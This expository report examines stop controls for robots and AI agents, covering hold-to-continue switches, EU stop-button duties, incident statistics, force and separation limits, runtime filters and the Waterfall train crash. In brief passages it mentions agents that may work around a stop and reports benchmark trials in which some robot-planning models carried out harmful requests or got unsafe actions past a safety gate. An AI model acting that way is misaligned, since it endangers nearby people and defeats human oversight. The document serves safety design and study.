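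| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The steps have to happen in a safe order |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | One stopped train affects the others |
| Distributed | AI agent | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Other parts may keep running, and the agent may work around the stop |

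In a chemical plant, the person who sees a danger may lack the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A care home could apply the same rule to a lifting robot, letting a cleaner call for a stop and a trained carer carry it out. But the cleaner would then lose the ability to stop the robot immediately, which is what makes the red button attractive.

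An AI agent that controls a robot arm fits two rows of the table. The arm is a simple case if a wall button cuts power to its motors, whatever the agent does. But the agent may have scheduled other tasks or sent instructions to other machines, and the button doesn't stop those. According to Axios, powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. One product it describes, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. For a robot, this kind of stop could supplement the wall button but not replace it.

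### European stop duties and their dates

The EU AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to provide a stop. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The system's supplier must build this in. Perez notes that the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt or on what evidence, and that no public authority has power over the button.

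The duty doesn't bind anyone yet. For stand-alone systems, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates shortly beforehand. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new ones:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III, which include employment and education.
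- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Most robots will be regulated differently, because the Omnibus also moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, refers to the section of the AI Act that includes Article 14 and sets the same deadline of 2 August 2028. Robot makers should therefore expect some version of the stop-button duty, though the Commission has yet to settle the wording.

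That duty may not reach every AI agent that moves a robot. It will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself a regulated product. A vision system that detects people and stops the arm is clearly a safety component. An AI planner that only chooses the arm's movements, while separate hardware keeps people safe, might not be covered.

The Machinery Regulation sets its own stop requirements, which apply from 20 January 2027 whether or not a machine contains AI. The consolidated text (European Union, 2026) requires one or more emergency stops on every machine, except portable hand-held or hand-guided machines and machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk. Like ISO 13850, the Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards.

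Its rule on multiple control positions is close to the bystander argument. If a machine can be operated from several places, using one set of controls must lock out the others, except for the stop controls, so people at the other positions can still stop the machine.

Under the same Regulation, if a machine has to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, its hazardous functions may operate only through hold-to-continue controls and only in reduced-risk conditions. If the designer can't meet these and two related conditions together, other measures must make the area safe. The division is much the same in ISO 10218, with press-to-stop for machines whose safeguards are in place and hold-to-continue for those without them.

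Section 3.2.4 of Annex III adds a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, describes the function's purpose as safe remote stopping. The machine must let a supervisor receive information about it from a distance. The supervisor steps in only when something goes wrong, and without this information, a supervisor who can't see the field wouldn't know when to press the button.

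### Seven binding duties in forty instruments

Stop duties are rare in laws written specifically for AI. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop a system or service, to be able to stop it, or to obey an official who orders a stop. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's AI law. The other four act on a service or its use, for instance by letting a regulator suspend a chatbot service.

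The Korean and Vietnamese laws give officials a more direct role than the EU's stop-button clause. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though the recipient may refuse for good cause. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require suspension or recall.

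Perez's survey understates how much law applies to robots. It leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate an older activity into which AI has since been incorporated. That criterion also excludes the Machinery Regulation, although its emergency stop duty applies to a robot arm whether or not it has an AI planner. The survey is better evidence about software agents, which have no comparable body of older product law.

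### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. He resolved their disagreements by rules set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

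In 972 cases, or about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing it after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from private decisions such as a developer withdrawing a product, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from platform or cloud providers. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been available but unused in 340. That is awkward for anyone who thinks providing a stop is enough, though "available" here includes legal powers as well as switches. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, either the technology or the authority to require its use. The missing element depended heavily on the type of harm:

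| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Perez acknowledges that the data have weaknesses. The database contains reported incidents, so it is less likely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm, which partly explains the low rate of stopping. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are easier to report than quiet failures. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez picked 24 hard or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

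The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. He has no figure for how often the two models agreed on it, and one of his rules classified deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law. The comparison by type of harm was also exploratory, since he hadn't registered it as a hypothesis beforehand. The deepfake rule mainly affects the first three rows, so it does little to explain why physical harms look so different.

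The physical row alone is still a poor guide to robots. Of its 51 cases of missing technology, nine involved robots, 15 involved vehicles, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, which mostly contributed to self-harm or gave harmful medical advice. The missing technology wasn't necessarily a stop button, either. Perez gives two examples where he identifies it as real-time detection of the hazard. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, and a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall. The Tesla had a brake pedal, but its cameras didn't distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky.

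## The case for built-in limits and automatic stops

A hold-to-continue switch stops the robot only if an incapacitated operator lets go, and a stop button works only if somebody presses it in time. Many robot engineers would rather make the robot too slow and weak to injure anyone it hits, or have sensors stop it before it reaches anyone. They would keep the two human controls as backups.

Much of collaborative robotics, in which robots work beside people without a fence, already takes this position. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues list the four methods that ISO's robot standard allows in a shared workspace. The robot can stop when a person enters, let a person lead it by hand, adjust its speed to the person's distance, or limit the force of a collision. Only hand-guiding needs a continuing signal from a person.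 Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and concluded that it now treats collaborative work as an ordinary part of industrial robotics.

In the formula for comparing the two controls, these engineers want to raise c, the value of the machine continuing unwatched. Suppose a gentler arm raises c from −10 to −1. With lapses in one period out of twenty, the average value of a press-to-stop period rises by 0.45, more than the 0.30 gained from a held switch. The gentler arm also helps when the operator faints with her hand still closed, which a held switch doesn't. Once c rises above −2.5, with the other starting values unchanged, the held switch loses more value through nuisance stops than it gains by stopping the machine during lapses.

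### How hard a robot may push

Under *power and force limiting*, a robot may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt. ISO/TS 15066, now part of ISO 10218, gives a maximum force for each part of the body. The table shows some of these values, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last column gives the weight that would press equally hard.

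| Body region | Maximum force | Equivalent weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Face | 65 N | 7 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 11 kg |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 13 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 14 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 14 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 21 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 22 kg |

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits largely to an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits also draw on earlier German recommendations on minor injuries.

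ISO/TS 15066 generally allows at least twice as much force for contact lasting less than half a second as for slow pressing or clamping, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. A person who is bumped can also usually recoil, while someone pinned against a wall has to bear the force until the robot backs off.

The robot has to respect the limit before it touches anyone, so engineers convert the force into a maximum speed. They model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's flesh. The flesh is most compressed at the moment when both masses are moving at the same speed. It then holds all the energy that the collision has taken out of their motion. Setting that energy equal to the most the flesh can store before it hurts gives:

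**½·μ·v² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μ·k)**

Here v is the maximum speed, F the permitted force and k the stiffness of the flesh. The reduced mass μ is m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H), where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg might hit the woman's hand. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If her hand is free to recoil, μ is 0.57 kg, the doubled limit of 280 newtons applies, and the arm may move at about 1.4 m/s. If her hand is against the wall and can't recoil, μ is the arm's full 10 kg. The clamped limit of 140 newtons then restricts the arm to 0.16 m/s, less than an eighth of the earlier speed. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation for trapped body parts because ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for them but doesn't change the masses. An arm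 that could also hit her face would have to move slowly even if she were free to recoil.

These calculated speeds are less certain than they look. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. According to Zanella and colleagues, this estimate is often too cautious and slows the robot needlessly, but in some poses it is too low and permits an unsafe speed. The specification also doesn't clearly distinguish a bump from a clamp. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, points out that one of its definitions counts any contact with a trapped body part as clamping, while another also requires the force to last. A robot that pinches a hand and immediately backs away could therefore fall under either limit, one of which is twice the other.

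Pain thresholds vary too. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that participants began to feel pain below the ISO limits, but the most they could bear lay above those limits, and very few bruised. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that results differed considerably between studies because the contact conditions differed. The gap between discomfort and injury makes this tolerable for most factory workers. That gap is less reassuring for the woman in the shower if she has thin skin or brittle bones, because the Mainz volunteers were healthy.

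The 2025 edition requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of contact in the finished application. Hartmann and colleagues expect the equipment and paperwork to raise costs even for simple installations, and perhaps to discourage collaboration where it isn't strictly necessary.

### How far away a robot must stop

The other main method, *speed and separation monitoring*, tries to prevent contact with a moving robot altogether. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. The distance it needs for this is the protective separation distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out as:

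**S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r**

- **S_h** is how far the person moves while the robot responds and brakes.
- **S_r** is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- **S_s** is how far it moves while braking.
- **C** is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
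- **Z_r** is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the default speed in the standard, while the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.05 m before braking and, if it slows steadily, another 0.075 m while braking, for a combined total of 0.765 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses the same two speeds and gives about 0.8 m for a small robot arm.

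Adding 0.1 m for reach and 0.05 m for sensor uncertainty would bring the total to about 0.92 m. Uncertainty in the robot's own position adds very little, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts it at typically a tenth of a millimetre. The allowance for reach may need to be much larger if the scanner is near the floor and detects legs. A person leaning forward can have a hand most of a metre ahead of their legs.

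Most of the distance comes from the person's walking, so the robot's speed matters mainly because it affects braking time. If the robot moved at half the speed and braked just as hard, it would stop in 0.15 seconds. The distance before uncertainties would fall from 0.765 m to 0.44 m, with about three quarters of the reduction coming from the person having less time to walk.

Published work has found weaknesses in how engineers apply the formula. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated the braking distance from half the robot's top speed, as the example above does, which is right only if the robot slows evenly. A robot that kept its full speed for most of the 0.3 seconds would travel up to 7.5 cm further. Pereira and colleagues object to relying on predictions of where a person will probably go, because a system has to allow for every movement the person could make. The default walking speed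 doesn't cover all of these movements. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 seconds and would reach the robot in the example before it stopped, even with the allowances for uncertainty.

The formula can also stop robots too often. *Human–Machine Differentiation* proposes distinguishing people from machines, so that a driverless cart entering the workspace needn't slow the robot as much as a person would. Fixed zones, where the robot halts whenever anyone enters, waste even more time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common compromise. A laser scanner monitors an inner field, where the robot must stop, and an outer field, where it slows linearly as a person approaches. When the person is halfway between the two boundaries, the robot moves at half speed.

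Pereira and colleagues went further and had the robot check every short stretch of movement in advance. The robot can start a stretch only if it has found a way to stop at the end of it before any person could arrive. While it executes one stretch, it checks the next. If that check fails, or if a sensor malfunctions, it performs the stop it has already checked. Like a held switch, the software stops the robot by default and lets it move only while permission keeps being renewed, but the permission comes from a calculation instead of a person's grip.

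They tested this on people over three non-consecutive days, comparing it with a robot that stopped whenever someone entered a fixed zone. The checked system spent 36 per cent less time stopped. People came to feel safer with both systems. However, a motion-capture system tracked the participants, which gives better information than a factory scanner would.

An automatic stop based on separation can't protect the woman in the shower once the washing starts, because the arm has to touch her. It could still stop the arm when a carer leans in.

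### An assembly task with and without a held switch

An experiment by Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues comes close to directly comparing automatic stops with hold-to-continue. In *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing* (2019), 20 inexperienced university students assembled part of a diesel engine with the help of a UR5, a Universal Robots arm. Each student used three systems.

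In the baseline, the robot moved only while the student held down a dead man's switch. In the other two, a depth camera on the ceiling monitored a danger zone around the robot, and the robot stopped if anything entered. One version projected this zone onto the work surface, and the other displayed it as a virtual fence in a HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality headset. The students still pressed buttons to start the robot and to confirm changes in the workspace, but they didn't have to hold down a switch while it moved.

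With the camera-based systems, the students finished 21 to 24 per cent faster, and the robot spent 57 to 64 per cent less time idle. They also rated physical and mental stress on a five-point scale:

| Statement | Held switch | Projector | Headset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The job has a low risk of accident | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| The safety system improves the workflow in a safe way | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
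| Posture and movements are suitable | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The job requires a lot of physical effort | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The job requires analysing a lot of information | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The held switch probably mattered less to this result than the baseline's separation of student and robot. Students using the switch had to stay 4 metres from the robot whenever it moved, so they couldn't work beside it and had to walk over to it each time. The baseline robot also didn't help with the heaviest step. It fetched a 4.3 kg shaft and left the student to fit it alone, whereas in the other systems the robot carried the weight while the student guided the shaft into place. That may account for most of the difference in physical effort. Hietanen and colleagues compared shared work with separated work, so their results don't show how a held switch would have performed at the same distance as the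 other systems.

The headset's ratings are a better guide to automatic stops. The headset saved about as much time as the projector, but the students thought it the least safe of the three. They complained that its field of view was narrow and that holograms seemed closer than they were. People evidently need to see where an automatic stop will act to trust it. The held switch also had a weakness. One student noticed after a short session that somebody could keep it pressed by putting an object on it.

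### Limits on someone else's commands

A force limit applies to the whole arm, and a separation limit applies to everyone nearby. Some tasks need a finer rule that lets the robot touch one thing but not the thing next to it. A *runtime filter* can enforce such a rule by checking each command before it reaches the motors and changing any that would break the rule.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to operate one of two electrical switches mounted side by side on a wall. Throwing the wrong switch in a substation could be dangerous, and the operator's commands may be imprecise or late. Before the work began, the robot's head camera measured the scene, and the filter put a virtual box around everything the tool mustn't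 touch, but not around the switch the operator had chosen.

The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a rule that limits how fast the tool may approach a forbidden object. In a common form of the rule, the speed limit is the distance left before a boundary multiplied by a constant. The boundary here was 5 cm from the box. With a constant of 2 per second (an invented value), a tool 15 cm from the box may approach at up to 20 cm per second, a tool 7 cm away at up to 4 cm per second, and a tool 5 cm away not at all. The filter leaves safe commands unchanged and replaces any other command with the closest one that satisfies the rule.

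If the operator keeps pushing towards the wrong switch at the boundary, the arm returns to its starting position and resumes only after recalibration and an explicit command. The operator therefore can't override the limit by continuing to push.

The robot operated the chosen switch in ten of twelve rounds, including every round in which the target stayed the same, and it never operated the wrong one. In a separate simulation with push buttons, all nine attempts with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it.

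A filter of this kind doesn't depend on who sends the commands, so it could sit between an AI agent and a robot arm just as it sat between the headset and the G1. But it relies on a model of the scene, which Liu and colleagues built once, while the robot stood still, from regions they had selected for each scene. Anyone who stepped in afterwards would be missing from the model. Their filter is also software running beside the robot's ordinary controls, not a safety-rated channel.

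### Robot models that stop themselves

AI developers are also trying to put the stop inside the model that plans the robot's actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's current robot models and a new test called ASIMOV-Agentic. One model reasons about the task and plans the steps, and another turns each step into movement. The test measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a human to intervene when it is unsure. According to Parada, the reasoning model can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

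Such a model could catch dangers that a force limit misses, such as a request to wash someone with water that is too hot. The evidence on how reliably models do this is mixed. *ARC* (2026) summarizes an earlier version of Google DeepMind's test, in which no leading model of 2025 kept its violations of a robot's physical limits below 30 per cent. Newer models have improved, but some still carry out harmful requests. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models unsafe instructions for a robot. Four, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials, but not all.

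A second check between the model and the robot helps, but how much can depend on the model. *LEASH* (2026) tested a gate that reviews each action a language model proposes for a robot. With GPT-6 Luna planning, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got past the gate. With Gemini 4 Argon, 13 got past, because the model sometimes did not follow the safety policy despite its strong spatial understanding. A cap on motor force would be the same whichever model was planning.

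Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as a replacement for such caps. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The company says an earlier robot model stops work when a person enters its area, but warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Harm within the limits

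Force limits were made for accidental bumps, but many useful robots touch people on purpose. A razor can cut a face with a small fraction of the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows there. Part of the reason is pressure, which depends on the area of contact as well as the force. If a needle's tip has an area of 0.01 square millimetres, a push of 1 newton produces a pressure of 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. The specification also limits pressure, but it deals with sharp objects mainly by keeping them off the robot. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that it doesn't allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface. That is sensible for a robot that packs boxes, but it rules out one that shaves people or gives injections.

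Blunt contact can also do harm within the force limits. Suppose the woman in the shower weighs 60 kg and the wet stool has a friction coefficient of 0.2. Friction then holds her in place against a sideways push of up to about 118 newtons. An arm pressing steadily on her back with 150 newtons could push her onto the floor, even though that force is well under the limit of 210 newtons. With a robot that lifts people, the worst injury may come from too little force, if its arms give way.

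Engineers can address much of this with limits designed for the task. A guard can limit how far a blade protrudes, a syringe can hold a single dose, and a valve can cap the water temperature. The filter on the G1 similarly permits contact with one object and forbids it with another. These limits work even when nobody is paying attention. But somebody has to foresee each kind of harm and find a way to measure it, and the more varied the robot's work, the more likely the designer is to have missed one.

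Some reasons to stop are also hard to measure. The woman may want the arm to stop because the sponge has touched a sore spot, or because she has had enough. Force, distance and temperature can all be within their limits at that moment, so the arm will keep going unless she has a control that stops it.

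## Fatigue, habit and operators who defeat the control

Hold-to-continue and press-to-stop controls can both fail during the same lapse. A passenger train that crashed south of Sydney in 2003 had one of each, and both failed within just over a minute.

### A train with both controls

The driver held down a foot pedal, and the train would cut power and brake if he took his feet off it. A guard at the other end also had an emergency brake. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, *Waterfall*, the driver probably became incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall station, with the train at full power. A separate commission of inquiry concluded that his heart had stopped. About 70 seconds later, the train entered a curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h, and overturned. The crash killed the driver and six of the 47 passengers.

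The pedal worked much like a three-position enabling device, but its middle position was very easy to hold. On the trains investigators measured, a driver had to press with 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg, to set the pedal. It then stayed set until the force dropped to somewhere between 39 and 54 newtons, which is less than a limp leg can exert.

The investigators then recruited three police officers of the driver's height and weight to act as incapacitated drivers in a simulator. They found that a driver weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward, could keep the pedal down with the weight of his legs alone. The dead driver had weighed about 118 kg. One foot was enough if he sat with his legs crossed, and knees or shoes wedged under the desk or a heater could also keep the pedal down. An incapacitated driver could also keep the cab's other held control, a twist grip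 on the power lever, in its twisted position, but the testers couldn't reproduce this reliably.

The Waterfall accident suggests that p, the chance that a lapse releases the control, can differ greatly between operators. Suppose one driver in ten is heavy enough to hold the pedal down while unconscious, and everyone else releases it. The average p is then 0.9, above the break-even point of 0.2, but the pedal does not protect the heaviest drivers or their passengers.

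The railway had known about this for years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that the weight of his own legs held the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem, and later calculated that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kg for this to happen. The investigators found no evidence that anyone then made the pedal safer.

The guard had a press-to-stop control, but before using it he had to realise that the train was going too fast and wouldn't slow for the curve. He probably also had to try to call the driver, since drivers expected guards to call before braking. The speed alone gave him little reason for alarm, because trains often exceeded the 75 km/h limit on the straight before the curve and he knew this driver to be careful. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about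 anything. He understood what was happening only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* examines the difficulty of deciding when to step in, using plans to turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptions, who would leave aircraft alone unless something went wrong. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if they wait for that evidence, they may have no time left to act on it.

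### Tired hands

An alert operator can also let go of a held control because holding it has become uncomfortable. A muscle that stays tense squeezes its blood vessels, so it gets less oxygen and tires much sooner than one that tenses and relaxes. An old rule in ergonomics, based on Walter Rohmert's experiments around 1960, was that people could keep up half their maximum force for about a minute and 15 per cent of it more or less indefinitely. Later researchers found that even 10 per cent becomes tiring over an hour or so.

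The stiffest enabling switch that IDEC's engineers compared takes about 12 newtons to hold. If the woman in the shower can grip with 150 newtons, that is 8 per cent of her strength, which she could probably manage for a ten-minute wash. If arthritis has reduced her grip to 60 newtons, the same switch takes 20 per cent, and her grip may well fail before the arm has finished. Either the arm then stops when nothing is wrong, or someone uses a rubber band to hold the switch in place.

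A lighter spring is less tiring to hold down, but it makes the switch more like the Waterfall pedal, which the weight of an incapacitated driver's legs could hold down. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg weighs about 6 newtons, so a limp hand resting on a switch that needs only 3 newtons could keep it closed. Switches that people squeeze between fingers and palm mostly avoid this problem, because relaxed fingers open regardless of the hand's weight.

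Drivers of the type of train that crashed at Waterfall had complained for years about injuries resembling repetitive strain. The railway responded by changing the direction the power handle twisted. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that this was the only change anyone had made to the held controls.

### Making the driver let go

Railways in Germany and several neighbouring countries use a device called *Sifa*, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit. In the common version, the driver holds a pedal or button down for up to 30 seconds and must then release it briefly. If he doesn't, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and then the train brakes. The device requires the release because an unconscious driver's leg could hold the pedal down. Another version also measures the distance travelled since the driver last responded.

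This arrangement delays braking. If the two warnings last five seconds altogether and the driver collapses just after releasing the pedal, the train runs for 35 seconds before it brakes, which at 100 km/h is almost a kilometre. That may be acceptable on a straight line with signals behind the train, but it would be far too long for a robot arm. An arm moving at 250 mm per second covers nearly nine metres in that time, all of it within reach of one person.

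A shorter cycle catches a lapse sooner but gives the operator more chances to miss a release. With a 30-second cycle, a ten-minute wash requires 20 releases. If the woman misses one in 200, about 10 per cent of her washes will stop unnecessarily. With a five-second cycle, the wash requires 120 releases and the share rises to about 45 per cent. It is better to add a periodic release to a held switch than to replace the switch with it. The switch can stop the wash in the first few seconds after she faints if her grip loosens, and the periodic release stops it if her hand stays closed.

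People can also learn the rhythm of a control that requires a regular movement. The East German railway introduced a version of the control called Sifa86 after serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep but the pedal had kept moving. A light came on after random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button in response. A drowsy driver can keep up a regular foot movement for some time, but is less likely to notice and answer a light that comes on unpredictably.

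Many Australian trains had a related vigilance control, though the Waterfall train did not. The more advanced kind was task-linked, so ordinary driving actions counted as evidence that the driver was responsive, and speed-sensitive, so the driver had less time to respond when the train was going fast. Only this kind could complete its cycle, from waiting to braking, in under 60 seconds. A study for the commission concluded that it would have slowed the Waterfall train enough to prevent the crash, but the NSW Ministry of Transport warned against treating it as a substitute for the pedal, because on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the cycle finished.

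### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in experiments he published as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face one step each second, and a few times in each half hour it jumped two steps. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.

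Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. One view is that watching for a rare signal is hard work and uses up the capacity to do it. Another is that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. Watchers can also become less willing to report a signal they aren't sure of as they learn that signals are rare, which would happen even to a supervisor who never tired.

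Suppose a carer is watching a robot arm that makes one dangerous movement in every thousand. She sees it twitch, and a twitch is 20 times as likely before a dangerous movement as before a normal one. The odds that the next movement is dangerous are then 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. She should press the stop button if an injury would be more than fifty times as bad as a needless stop, and it usually would be. But if she presses it at every twitch, she will make about fifty needless stops for each necessary one, and she may start waiting for a clearer sign. The Waterfall guard had no doubt learnt in a similar way that a speeding train usually doesn't crash.

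A robot technician is in a worse position than Mackworth's volunteers, because watching for a fault is only part of the job. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), a conference paper indexed by NIOSH, the American institute for research on workplace safety, raised this objection to studies of how fast people react to a robot. Those studies assume that the person sees the robot move, but someone adjusting a gripper may be looking at a screw. In 27 of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, the injured person had been adjusting, repairing or programming a machine. In a larger set of 170 cases, 145 involved a robot that started without warning, moved out of control, or was thought to have stopped when it, or a machine it was attached to, was still running.

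*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* measured how far a robot arm overran before people stopped it, and how often people failed to respond to a movement they should have noticed. Nine men in their twenties, none of whom programmed or maintained robots for a living, watched a General Electric P-50 arm moving slowly. Sometimes the arm continued past the point where they expected it to stop, and they had to press a button to halt it.

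Slowing a robot down helps when the technician reacts late, but not when the technician never notices the movement. At 250 mm per second, the usual limit for manual work, each second of delay adds 25 cm of travel, so halving the speed halves the distance. If the movement goes unnoticed, the arm keeps going until it meets something, whatever its speed. The volunteers also knew that their task was to watch the arm, so a technician with other things to do would probably miss more.

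### People who see the danger and don't press

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Perez reports from the surveillance video that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes, some on the stairs alongside. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived and stopped the escalator at 5:21.

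About a dozen people walked past before anyone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A vigilance decrement doesn't explain the delay, since nobody had been watching the escalator for long and a man lying at the foot of it is easy to notice. Some riders may have thought he was drunk or asleep. But two people evidently saw that he needed help, and they tried to pull him free by hand while the escalator kept running.

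The transit authority responded by reminding people that anyone can press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator (quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*). Fire officials in the neighbouring City of Cambridge went a little further in *Escalator Safety* (2026), advising riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider. This time somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The authority's campaign may have helped, but the circumstances were also easier. WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reported that the person standing directly ahead of the rider pressed the button. That person was there when the accident happened, whereas the riders in February came upon a man already lying there.

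It seems unusual for everyone in a crowd to do nothing. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But training and a formal duty don't guarantee that someone will stop a dangerous action. When an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up close to the runway, airline rules generally require the pilot to abandon the landing and go around. Pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Most of the others presumably end in an ordinary landing, so a pilot who ignores the rule will nearly always seem to have been right.

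### Consent and exception in the laboratory

If people are poor at spotting the rare action that needs a veto, they might do better when the machine waits for approval, an arrangement called management by consent. Experiments with drones and aircraft have tested both this and management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, summarises this work and a companion study by the same group. Management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the operator approves, had clear advantages over flying the drones manually. In one study, operators also performed best and best understood what was going on under consent. In a later one, consent did no better than management by exception,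 in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it.

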